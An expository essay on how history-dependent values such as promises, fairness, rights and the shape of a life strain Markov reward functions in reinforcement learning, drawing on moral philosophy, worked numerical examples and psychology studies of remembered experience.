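# History-dependent values and the limits of Markov reward

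## What is a history-dependent value, and what is a Markov reward?

A history-dependent value is one whose satisfaction can't be determined from the present state alone, because it depends on what happened before. For example, to judge whether Anna kept a promise, we have to know what she promised, and the present state may not show that. Gratitude, loyalty and fairness over time also depend on history.

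Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get as high a numerical score as it can. The score for each step, called the reward, usually depends only on the situation at that step, the action, and the situation that follows, and not on anything earlier. Researchers call such a reward Markov, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied chains of random events in which the next event depends only on the present one. Markov rewards can express some history-dependent values quite well and others only badly, so anyone who wants to state a human value as a reward needs to know which kind it is.

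### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, uses a hole of golf as an example, and it illustrates most of the terms. The state is the location of the ball. An action is a choice of club and a swing. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over several actions, to each situation. "Putter on the green, driver everywhere else" is a stationary policy because it depends only on the current state. The reward is −1 for every stroke until the ball is in the hole. The history, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions the player passes through, such as tee, driver, fairway, driver, green, putter, hole. The return is the sum of the rewards along that history, which is −3 here.

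Golf ends, so a plain sum will do. A landlord who collects a rent of 1 every month for ever would have an infinite sum, and for such cases the textbook shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the first month's rent counts as 1, the second as 0.9, the third as 0.81, and the endless series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards. When chance is involved, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over the histories its policy might produce. States, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards and γ make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field.

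Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The hypothesis doesn't mention history. The restriction to the present comes from the formal model, which defines reward as a function $R(s, a, s')$ of the state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) make this restriction explicit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where a reward function may depend on a state, a state and an action, or a state, an action and a next state, but never on the history.

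Abel and colleagues support restricting reward to Markov functions by pointing out that several sciences already treat reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of buying a solar panel. They also doubt that an agent could learn a general history-based reward, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Ten states and twenty steps allow 10²⁰ different sequences of states. Markov reward also suits standard algorithms, which compute a state's value once and reuse it however the agent got there. If the reward depends on the route, a state no longer has a single value to reuse.

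Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove raised this problem in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand, perhaps within the last few steps. But the state "coffee just delivered" is the same whether or not anybody asked. They noted that one can usually find a state space in which the *effects* of a robot's actions depend only on the present state. Doing the same for rewards is harder. The same problem arises in golf if one cares about more than the number of strokes. A ball that the player nudged with a foot lies exactly where an honest shot could have put it, and how it got there doesn't affect the next shot.

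### A coin that may be a loan

In a smaller example, an agent receives a coin that is equally likely to be a gift or a loan it has promised to repay. Both lead to the same state, "at home with a coin", where the agent either keeps the coin or returns it to the person it came from. Keeping the coin is worth 1 and returning it is worth 0. Breaking a promise subtracts 4, so keeping a borrowed coin is worth 1 − 4 = −3.

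| What the agent does | If a loan | If a gift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays a loan, keeps a gift | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always hands the coin over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always keeps the coin | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Keeps a loan, hands back a gift | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |

An agent that remembers where the coin came from can follow the first row and average 0.5. An agent that does not remember can only follow one of the two middle rows or a mixture of them. If it keeps the coin with probability *p*, it averages −*p*, so its best average is 0, which it gets by handing back every coin, including gifts. Which mistake such an agent makes depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a broken promise were 1.5, the agent would do best by always keeping the coin, which would break every promise and average 0.25.

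Suppose instead that the agent has a perfect memory, but the reward depends only on the current state and action. For the state "at home with a coin", the designer can then choose only two numbers, a reward *x* for keeping the coin and a reward *y* for handing it over. Always keeping it earns *x*, and always handing it over earns *y*. The promise-keeper, who repays only if the coin was a loan, earns each reward half the time. Its average is (*x* + *y*)/2, which is never above the larger of the two. The best the designer can do is set *x* = *y*, which makes the promise-keeper tie with every other agent, including one that keeps loans and hands back gifts. A bonus or fine at the moment of borrowing doesn't help, because it comes before the choice and is the same whatever the agent does next.

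No Markov reward on this state, then, can favour repaying only the loans. The agent may remember perfectly well, but it has nothing to gain by using what it remembers. The example is one instance of a general fact that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use to explain their own results: under a Markov reward, some stationary policy always reaches the highest expected return. (Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, even for policies that depend on the state alone.)

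One bit of memory is enough to fix the coin example. It splits the state in two, "at home with a borrowed coin" and "at home with one's own coin". Keeping the coin earns a reward of −3 in the first state and 1 in the second, and handing it over earns 0 in both. This reward depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markov, and a stationary policy now averages 0.5.

The designer changed the description of the state between the two versions, not the value of promises. Whether a reward is Markov therefore depends on the state description as much as on the reward. Sutton and Barto say the Markov property is best seen as a restriction on the state, which must include everything in the past that makes a difference for the future. We can describe the problem with the coin as a reward that isn't Markov or as a state that leaves out relevant history. Bacchus and colleagues took the second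 view and added variables to the state that track the relevant past. Later researchers built reward machines, small automata that, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), hold enough memory to make the reward Markov again.

A reward function takes a particular description of the world as its input, so it can take a loan into account only if that description includes the loan. The complete physical state of the world may always contain the past, for example in the lender's brain or on a slip of paper in a drawer, but that is little help to the designer if the description leaves it out. A promise made without witnesses to someone who has since forgotten it also casts doubt on whether the physical state always contains the past.

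Whether a reward is Markov depends on what the state includes. Language models are an example. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup for training them by reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt together with all the text the model has produced so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The discount factor is commonly 1, and the reward is typically zero until the end, when the whole response receives a single score. Under this setup, that score counts as a Markov reward because the final state is the entire history, including any promise made in the first line.

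Yuan and Xie (2026), however, argue in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* that an ever-growing history makes learning needlessly hard. They trained two small neural networks on a combination lock with ten positions, where each wrong move sends the agent back to the start. The network that received the current position learnt the combination within 30,000 steps. The network that received the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000. With a language model of about four billion parameters, replacing the history with the current position raised accuracy on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 2.5% to 76.1%. In these puzzles, though, only the current position matters. Yuan and Xie also suggest keeping only the latest draft when a model revises its own writing. The coin problem could return there, because the value may depend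 on something in an earlier draft that the state no longer contains.

### Four things a value may depend on

Values can depend on the past in different ways. The four categories below are a working classification, and some values fit more than one.

A value may depend on whether something happened in the past. The loan and the coffee that somebody asked for are both examples. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives an everyday example in which someone hands out 24 doughnuts, one at a time, to three children who eat them on the spot. Looking at the children doesn't show how many each has had, so judging whether the shares were fair requires having kept count.

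A history-dependent value may also depend on the order and pattern of events, even when the totals are the same. Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for delivering 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries over four months. Under the first plan, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B receives 20,000 in each of the last two. Under the second, both receive 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan. But halfway through the first plan, A has all of its doses and B has none, so if early doses save lives, the second plan seems fairer. Because the final totals can't distinguish the plans, Alamdari and colleagues define fairness as a function of the history and let the judge assess it every month, at every step, or after every million doses. In practice, COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, wanted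 participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past allocations as an input.

A value can also depend on the agent's own thinking and intentions. Suppose two people each find a wallet and return it the same afternoon with the money still inside. One never considered doing anything else, while the other spent an hour working out whether he would be caught. Their outward histories are identical, but many people would still trust the first more. The formalism can represent this difference in principle, because Sutton and Barto allow states that are entirely mental, such as having just been surprised, and actions that only control what the agent thinks about. A designer can therefore include the hour of calculation in the history as another past event. In practice, whoever gives the reward usually sees only the returned wallet.

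Finally, a value may depend on what could have happened. Skalse and Abate borrow from philosophy the distinction between categorical facts, which concern what is actually the case, and modal facts, which concern what is possible or necessary. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Two hikers could walk the same coastal path to the same hut without turning round, while the way back stays passable for only one of them. Only that hiker has followed the instruction, although both took the same steps through the same places.

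The name "history-dependent" fits this fourth kind least well. If the environment is known, a designer could list every place with no way back and penalise entering it, and the present state would then be enough. Skalse and Abate grant this, but reply that making such a list is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of the environment, while much of the point of reinforcement learning is to set tasks for agents in environments that nobody has mapped. Other judgements of this kind do depend on the past. Whether a lifeguard is to blame for a drowning depends on whether she could have reached the swimmer in time, which depends on where she was standing and what would have happened if she had run.

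## Can promises and rights be captured by ranking outcomes?

Ownership depends on the past even more plainly than blame does. Suppose Ben has two bicycles and his neighbour Carla has none. She may have sold him hers yesterday, or he may have stolen it overnight, and we can't tell which from how many bicycles each has now. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, made this kind of difference central to his theory of justice. He distinguished historical principles, which make the justice of a distribution depend on how it came about, from end-result principles, which make it depend only on who has what now. His own principle was historical, since it gave people a right to whatever they justly acquired, or received by gift or free exchange from someone who had a right to it.

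He also argued against any principle that prescribes a fixed pattern of shares. Suppose everyone starts with the share that the reader thinks fair, and many basketball fans then each pay a little to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up far richer than the rest, although people only spent their own money. Keeping the original pattern would require repeatedly forbidding such payments or taking the money back. Critics reply that Nozick assumes the disputed claim that a fair share comes with an unlimited right to pass it on. But even critics who want to tax Chamberlain usually care whether he earned the money or stole it.

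The philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), counted keeping a promise among the duties that rest on a person's own earlier acts. He imagined a choice between keeping a promise, which would do 1,000 units of good for one man, and doing something else, which would do 1,001 units for somebody else. If only the amount of good mattered, the person should break the promise. Ross thought one extra unit plainly didn't justify that, though he allowed that a much larger difference could.

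John Rawls gave a different account in his essay "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955). He separated the question of whether a practice is worth having from whether an act within it is right. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, can defend the practice of promising because it lets people rely on each other's plans. But someone who makes a promise and then asks whether keeping it would do the most good has misunderstood what a promise is, much as a batter who asks for a fourth strike has misunderstood baseball. On either account, a person deciding what to do on Friday has to consider what she promised on Monday.

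Judging acts by their outcomes is still possible, because an outcome can include the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, utilitarians tend to count only what an act causes as its outcome, but philosophers now usually count everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. That includes the promise she made on Monday and her breaking it. An outcome in this broad sense is closer to a whole history than to a state, so it's easy to rank outcomes with broken promises lower. It is harder to capture how rights and promises limit what a person may do.

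### Rights as side constraints

Nozick thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of her goals but are not themselves goals. She first rules out every act that would violate somebody's rights, then chooses whichever remaining act serves her goals best. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", in which the goal is to minimise the total number of violations. The two views differ when one violation would prevent several. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) retells his example of a mob whose rampage will violate many people's rights unless someone violates the rights of one innocent person. Minimising violations would require violating that person's rights, which Nozick rejected because he held that nobody may use a person as a tool for other people's purposes.

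Pomona College lecture notes discuss a similar case, in which a sheriff could save innocent people by killing one. They add that the sheriff faces no conflict of duties, because he must not kill but doesn't have to save the others. He may save them if he can do so without violating a side constraint.

Many people share Nozick's reaction when the victim is a person, but not for everything they value. In *Nozick on Rights* (2019), a set of University of Virginia lecture slides, the lecturer expects most people to accept destroying one painting to save others, to reject killing one orphan to save others, and to disagree about killing one zebra in a burning zoo to save five. So a reward designer has to decide separately for each kind of thing whether harms may offset each other.

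Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. They have to explain why, if violating a right is so bad, it is wrong to violate one right to prevent more violations. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of deontology. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley 2013) describes a case in which one person can stop two others from violating two victims, but only by violating a third victim herself. Most people feel that she shouldn't. As Hogan explains, critics reply that deontologists then forbid an act that would bring about a world they ought to want, one in which more people respect the rule.

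One recent form of the argument concerns what an onlooker should hope for. In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), five people are each about to murder someone, and Protagonist may be able to stop them by killing a sixth person. If he does nothing, five people die. If he kills and it works, one dies, and if he kills and it fails, six die. *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* gives a short proof using such outcomes. Once Protagonist has killed, an onlooker should hope very strongly that the plan works, because failure would mean five more murders. Suppose she should also prefer that he do the right thing, which is nothing, than that he kill successfully. Then she must prefer his doing nothing to a failed attempt even more strongly than she prefers success to failure. But a failed attempt leads to only one more murder than doing nothing, which is too small a difference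 to justify so strong a preference.

A deontologist can avoid the contradiction by accepting that an onlooker may hope Protagonist does the wrong thing. That seems tolerable to me, but it has a drawback.

 What Protagonist ought to do no longer follows from any ranking of outcomes that he and the onlooker share.

Nozick did little to defend side constraints against this kind of pressure. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) agrees with him but concedes that he gave no sustained justification for them. It tries to supply one from each person's freedom not to sacrifice herself for the best overall outcome, arguing that if Carla may decline to give up her life for the greater good, other people may not take that decision away from her.

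### When all the breaches are one's own

Many deontologists answer the paradox by saying that constraints are agent-relative. On this view, each person must not violate rights herself, but she has no duty to reduce the total number of violations. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) discusses this answer, which doesn't help when the agent would commit all the violations herself.

Consider a roofer who has promised to finish Mrs Hall's roof today. If he does, he'll miss a timber delivery and break his promises to five other clients, all on the same later day. Suppose a reinforcement learning agent is in his position, and its designer has set a reward of −1 for each broken promise. Without discounting, breaking the promise to Mrs Hall costs 1 and keeping it costs 5, so the agent breaks it. With a discount factor γ, five breaches *n* days ahead cost $5\gamma^n$ in today's terms,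 and the agent keeps its promise to Mrs Hall only if

$$5\gamma^n < 1.$$

With γ = 0.9, five breaches have a total discounted penalty of about 1.03 if they are 15 days ahead and about 0.93 if they are 16 days ahead. The agent therefore breaks its promise to Mrs Hall if the other five promises fall due within 15 days, and finishes her roof if they fall due later. The shortest delay at which it finishes her roof is 3 days with γ = 0.5 and 161 days with γ = 0.99. Philosophers disagree about what the roofer should do, but none thinks the answer depends on whether the other clients expect him in 15 days or 16.

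A large penalty can stop the agent from breaking promises for money, but not from breaking one promise to avoid breaking five. If the penalty for each breach is 1,000, both sides of the comparison grow a thousandfold and the switch stays at 16 days.

Very steep discounting would make the agent keep today's promise every time. If γ is below 1/6, one breach today outweighs five breaches every day from tomorrow on, because $5(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = 5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is then less than 1. But the standard model applies the same γ to every reward, so the agent would also neglect almost everything else in the future. A benefit of 1,000 ten days away would count for less than 0.00002 today.

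*A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* (2021) defends a duty to commit fewer rights violations now when that is necessary to avoid committing more later, provided that the later ones are at least as serious. The argument rests on widely accepted requirements of consistency between a person's choices over time. Steuwer, in *Constraints, You, and Your Victims*, argues for the opposite conclusion on the grounds that what matters is the relation between the agent and the person the agent would wrong. This implies that Mrs Hall can hold the roofer to his word whatever he owes to five other people.

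It is easy to sympathise with a roofer who breaks a promise to one client, and calls to apologise, so that he can keep his promises to five others. It is much harder to accept the same reasoning from a man who planted a bomb that will kill five people tomorrow and who can disarm it only by killing a bystander today. Defenders of a duty to minimise one's own violations have to accept the reasoning in both cases or explain why the bystander is different from Mrs Hall.

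### Can any moral theory become a ranking?

Amartya Sen proposed in "Rights and Agency" (1982) to count rights violations as part of what makes a state of affairs bad. In his example, a gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper, and a friend can find out where only by breaking into another man's room. If rights are only constraints, the friend must stay out. If violations count in evaluating the outcome, she can weigh the break-in against the beating and may go in. Few people would blame her, so this is an advantage over Nozick's view. But the same weighing could favour sacrificing the innocent person to stop the mob, unless something else in the evaluation prevents it. Sen went on to explore rankings that depend on who is evaluating.

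Other philosophers turned this into a general strategy called consequentializing. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialize a rival theory, one looks for a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism judge the same acts right. James Dreier's method is to build whatever the theory treats as relevant into the outcomes. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, it counts as so bad that no amount of other good can make up for it.

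As with the roofer, giving broken promises more weight isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe, who could break a promise to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. However bad a broken promise is, two are worse than one, so the ranking would still favor Abe breaking his. Consequentializers therefore usually give Abe his own ranking, in which his breaking a promise is worse than Bert and Carl both doing so. Dreier holds that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, and Douglas Portmore makes a similar claim.

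Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, set out to show that the strategy has limits even on a generous definition of consequentialism. Let $A$ be the set of possible worlds that agent $i$ can choose between, and let $R_i(A)$ be the ones that are right to choose. Write $y \le x$ if $x$ is at least as good as $y$. A theory counts as consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of worlds satisfies

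$$R_i(A) = \{x \in A : y \le x \text{ for every } y \in A\}$$

for every agent and every set of options. Brown proves that a theory meets this definition only if it makes the same options right for everyone. Constraints fail this condition. Compare a world in which only Abe breaks a promise with a world in which only Bert does. If Abe had to choose between them, he ought to choose the world in which Bert breaks the promise, and Bert ought to choose the other. No single ranking puts each world above the other.

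The definition also requires that every choice include at least one right option. If breaking a promise is always wrong, someone who has promised to be in two places at noon has no right option. But any complete ranking of finitely many worlds has a best one. Dreier accepts that consequentialists can't reproduce such dilemmas, but he considers theories that allow them implausible.

Finally, a fixed ranking requires that if one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the wrong one stays wrong whenever the right one is available. Brown's counterexample is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best alternative would. Given options worth 80, 100 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If the option worth 120 is replaced by one worth 60, the threshold drops to 80, and the options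 worth 80 and 100 are both right. No fixed ranking can give both results, because it would have to place the option worth 80 below the option worth 100 in the first choice and level with it in the second.

The obvious answer to the example of Abe and Bert is to let the ranking depend on the agent. Brown considers a version that ranks pairs, each consisting of a world and a person in it. This gives the right verdicts, but so do many other rankings of these pairs, because nobody ever has to choose between being Abe in one world and being Bert in another. So there is no single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise. Brown claims only that agent-relative theories aren't consequentialist in his sense, not that they are incoherent. He also concedes that his argument assumes that any agent could face any choice. If only realistic choices count, Abe and Bert may never choose between the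 same two worlds, and requiring them to agree then has no effect.

Much of this disagreement is about what to call "consequentialism". Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, reserves the name for theories that rank options from a neutral perspective, which excludes Abe's private ranking. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues that even an agent-neutral theory can include constraints if it assesses states of affairs in the first person. The name matters less to someone designing a reward, because a reward function already belongs to a particular agent. If Abe's reward depends only on his own broken promises, he has no reason to break one to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs.

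Brown doesn't discuss time, but the roofer needs more than a ranking of his own, because all six promises are his. Portmore has suggested that rankings may have to depend on the time as well as the agent. On Monday, for instance, a breach that day might count 10 and any later breach 1, while on Friday a breach on Friday counts 10. The roofer then keeps his promise to Mrs Hall, because breaking it would count 10 and the five later breaches count only 5 in total. Later breaches still matter, so he would break the promise to avoid eleven of them. An absolute constraint would need to give today's breach a weight that no number of later ones can exceed. The roofer's ranking also changes from day to day, which raises the question of whether he should stick to plans he made under an earlier one.

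### Does the ranking explain anything?

A ranking of outcomes can match every verdict of a moral theory and still misrepresent why acts are right or wrong. Ross objected in 1939 that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad *because* breaking promises is wrong. A consequentializer who explains the wrongness by the badness has the explanation backwards. The objection is strongest when someone builds the ranking by asking which acts the original theory permits and ranking their outcomes highest. Such a ranking only records that theory's verdicts, so it gives no guidance in cases the theory hasn't already settled.

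Not every consequentializer needs the ranking to explain why acts are right or wrong, though. Dreier regards a theory and its consequentialized version as the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own deontological theory so that he can use decision theory to work out what it implies when the agent is unsure of the facts. He doesn't claim that the ranking explains the theory's verdicts. A designer who writes a reward for keeping promises can take the same attitude, provided that the reward gives the right verdicts in situations the designer didn't foresee.

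Portmore thinks that consequentialism is attractive in its own right and that a good ranking should explain why acts are wrong, as well as match our verdicts about them. He would say that Abe ought to prefer keeping his own promise because he has a special responsibility for what he himself does. Christopher Howard objected in 2021 that this misidentifies the reason. If the mafia will kill five strangers unless someone kills a sixth, Howard argues, the reason not to kill the sixth is that person's value, not a self-indulgent wish to keep one's hands clean. Defenders of Portmore's approach reply that the explanation can start with the victim's value. Because the agent owes the victim respect, he ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't kill her, and that in turn makes killing her wrong. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but it explains the wrongness mainly by the duty of respect,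 which a deontologist could appeal to directly.

Special responsibility also explains Abe's case better than the roofer's. It gives Abe a reason to care more about his own promises than about Bert's and Carl's, but the roofer is equally responsible for all six of his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether consequentializers can explain why it is sometimes wrong to violate a constraint even to minimise one's own violations. Steuwer's answer, that the roofer owes something to Mrs Hall in particular, would explain why, but it relies on her claim on him rather than on how good or bad the week turns out.

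## Is a life or an experience worth more than the sum of its moments?

How good a week is may depend on its history. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) argued that the value of a week, a year or a whole life is not, in general, the sum of the values of its moments. He distinguished momentary well-being, which is how well someone is doing at a particular time, from how well a longer stretch of life goes for that person. If he is right, we can't always score the roofer's week by scoring each day and adding up the seven numbers, as a return adds up the rewards along a history.

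### Two lives with the same total

One person has a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and years of setbacks, then success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. Another has a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then a run of disasters and a miserable old age. Suppose every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so the totals are the same. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better. He doesn't insist that they are right. It is enough for his argument that their judgement is reasonable, because it couldn't be if a life's well-being were just the sum of the well-being in its moments.

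Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes Larry Temkin's numerical example of a similar pair. One life has five twenty-year stretches, at levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The other has the same levels in reverse order, so both total 250. If the reversed life ended at 12 instead of 10, summing the levels would rank it above the first.

Velleman also thinks that after the first few chapters of a biography, we know how well the child did but still regard the value of the life as almost entirely open. But if well-being added up, fifteen happy years would permanently raise the lowest value the life could end with.

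So far this might only mean that later moments count for more, roughly as Michael Slote had proposed. Velleman disagreed. An aspiring politician offered ten years of success, in either his thirties or his fifties, probably won't care much which he gets if he knows nothing else. But he will care if he learns that the early decade comes before a collapse and the late one after a long climb.

Velleman's marriage example compares two lives that each include ten bad years of marriage. In one, the couple divorce and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, the couple stay together and the same marriage becomes happy. If each bad year scores 2 and each good year scores 8, both lives produce the same numbers in the same order. Velleman still thinks the second life may be better, because its bad years were the foundation of the good ones rather than a waste. He concludes that no formula can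 compute the value of a life from amounts of momentary well-being alone, even if it accounts for their order. For a designer, this is a much stronger claim than "order matters", because it implies that even a complete log of well-being at every moment would omit something that affects a life's value.

### Slope, story or ending

Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm take the preference for lives that improve over time at face value. Glasgow holds that a gain in well-being is good in itself and a loss is bad in itself, in addition to the value of the moments.

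Dorsey argues against this by comparing two weekends. In one, he has a great Friday with friends, drinks too much, and feels awful on Saturday and slightly better on Sunday. In the other, he is hung over on Friday, recovers slowly, and has the great evening on Sunday. If gains are good in themselves, the second weekend should be better. Dorsey can't see that it is, though Glasgow accepts that it is. Dorsey also imagines two people attached for life to machines that stimulate pleasure, one with the dial slowly rising and the other with it slowly falling. He thinks the direction makes no difference to them. His own explanation, which is close to Velleman's, is that an upward slope is usually a sign of something else valuable, such as a long project that succeeded. But it isn't always such a sign. The American footballer John Riggins peaked at 33 and the baseball manager Jack McKeon in his seventies,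 and Dorsey doesn't see this as a reason to prefer McKeon's life.

Dunkle (2021), in *Growth and the Shape of a Life*, thinks that the slope of a life is a sign of growth and that redeeming past troubles has no value of its own. Bruckner, in *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction*, holds that a life's shape is good for someone only if that person wants it.

In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Fletcher gives a case that explanations based on projects don't fit. Some children have conditions that end their lives very early. They are too young for any long project, but it still seems better for their lives to improve than to get worse. Fletcher doesn't conclude that an upward slope matters in itself, because making the beginning worse can also produce one. He imagines parents who move from Nice Town to Underwhelming Town to give their child a slightly worse start, and so an upward slope, while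 the adult years stay as they would have been. Fletcher thinks the parents have no reason to do this.

Glasgow's answer is that the benefit of a slope is always smaller than the difference between the first and last moments. Fletcher finds this coherent but ad hoc, since the slope would have to be worth so little that any loss of well-being outweighs it. A little algebra helps Glasgow here. Write $w_1, \dots, w_n$ for the levels of well-being and let the slope add $k$ times the overall gain:

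$$V = w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n + k(w_n - w_1)$$

Making the first moment worse by 1 takes 1 from the sum and adds $k$ through the slope. Any $k$ below 1 therefore rules out the move to Underwhelming Town, whether the sacrifice is large or tiny. The slope can still matter a good deal. With $k = 0.5$, Temkin's rising life scores 290 and the falling one 210. Fletcher can still object that the parents shouldn't have any reason to move, even an outweighed one.

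The two views are close, since collecting terms in the formula gives the first moment a weight of $1 - k$ and the last a weight of $1 + k$. Fletcher's own proposal keeps only the extra weight on the ending, so how well someone is doing at the end of life counts for more than how well they are doing at any other point. In support, he imagines two strangers in equal agony, one of them dying, and a single dose of painkiller. He would give it to the dying one, although pain at the end of life has no later effects. His proposal handles the short lives and gives nobody a reason to spoil a childhood, but it doesn't distinguish between the two marriages, because they end equally well.

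Hersch and Weltman (2025), in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, try to explain the preference without giving any weight to shape. They compare Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger, with a man who lives the same life in the usual order. That man gets 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 units of well-being, and Button gets them in reverse, so both lives total 52. Someone partway through Button's life would rather have the other man's future, but that is a wish for better things to come. People also prefer their bad times to be over. At any given moment within a life, both wishes favour the rising one, and neither is about the slope. If Button's fortunes turned halfway, he would get what he wanted, though his life would be V-shaped. This explains Temkin's pair quite well but helps less with the marriages, where the past and future levels are the same in both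 lives.

Some philosophers start from the whole life instead of its moments. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, argues that a short, mild headache makes someone worse off at the time without making their life any worse. He compares pleasures to colours. Extending a canvas painted in one drab colour doesn't make it more colourful, and another pleasure exactly like earlier ones may likewise add nothing to how pleasant a life was. He later rejected the idea of momentary well-being altogether. Bradley, in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, replies that people talk sensibly about lives that start badly and get better. Bradley also asks how pleasures could improve a life if they are worthless in themselves. Bramble (2021) answers that they get their value from the part they play in the whole.

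### What people choose and what they remember

George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners. Of these students, 86% preferred dinner at a fancy French restaurant to dinner at a local Greek one. Within that group, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two, but when offered both dinners, a month apart, 57% chose to have the Greek one first. Wanting the French dinner sooner on its own but later as part of a pair violates the axioms behind a discounted sum.

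In another question, 90% of 48 respondents would rather visit an irritating aunt this weekend and friends the next than the other way round. With half a year between the visits, only about half wanted the aunt first. This is awkward for Dorsey, who thinks that slope matters across a life but not across a weekend, because the preference nearly disappeared over the longer period. The preference may have more to do with looking forward to the friends and feeling relieved about the aunt than with any story.

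William Ross and Itamar Simonson (1991) found the same preference for a good ending when no story was involved. They asked people to compare losing $15 and then winning $85 with the same events in the opposite order, and 73% said they would be happier ending with the win.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 students hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

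Kahneman favoured the peak-end rule as an explanation. Under this rule, people remember an experience as roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last, and its length has little effect. Suppose each half-minute at 14°C has a discomfort of 8 and the warmer half-minute has a discomfort of 6. The short trial is then 8, 8 and the long one is 8, 8, 6. The long trial has more total discomfort, 22 against 16, but a lower peak-end score, 7 against 8.

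Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) tested the rule in hospitals. They asked 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having kidney stones broken up to rate their pain every minute, and later to judge the whole procedure. The judgements followed the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Length made almost no difference, although the shortest colonoscopy took 4 minutes and the longest more than an hour. They then ran a randomised trial with Joel Katz (2003) on 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which is uncomfortable but not very painful. Those patients rated the unpleasantness of the whole experience 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others, and were somewhat more likely to come back for another colonoscopy.

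Later evidence is stronger for the neglect of length than for the peak-end rule. In a meta-analysis, Balca Alaybek and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of about 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall ratings, and almost no correlation between length and ratings. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well as the peak-end score. Simon Kemp and colleagues (2008) followed 49 students on holiday and found that the peak-end rule was not an especially good predictor. The students' happiness on their most memorable or unusual day was a fairly good one.

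Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi (2001) asked people to judge whole lives rather than procedures. Participants read about Jen, a fictional woman who was extremely happy until she died suddenly and painlessly. Some read a version with five extra years that were pleasant, but less so than before. Participants rated the longer life as less desirable than the shorter one. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. When the life was miserable, adding years that were still bad, but less so, raised its rating.

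In the cold-water study, the longer trial contained all the discomfort of the shorter one plus some more. The students chose it from memory, so their choice is good evidence of how they remembered the trials but poor evidence that more pain was better for them. In the colonoscopy trial, patients did benefit. They remembered the procedure as less unpleasant, and more of them returned for screening. But someone who values a life by adding up its moments can count both benefits as effects on later moments.

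Jen's readers didn't have to rely on memory, since her whole life was on the page. But Diener and colleagues noted that many people who rate the short, wonderful life higher would surely choose the extra years if offered them. An agent that maximised such ratings would have a reason to let Jen die at her happiest.

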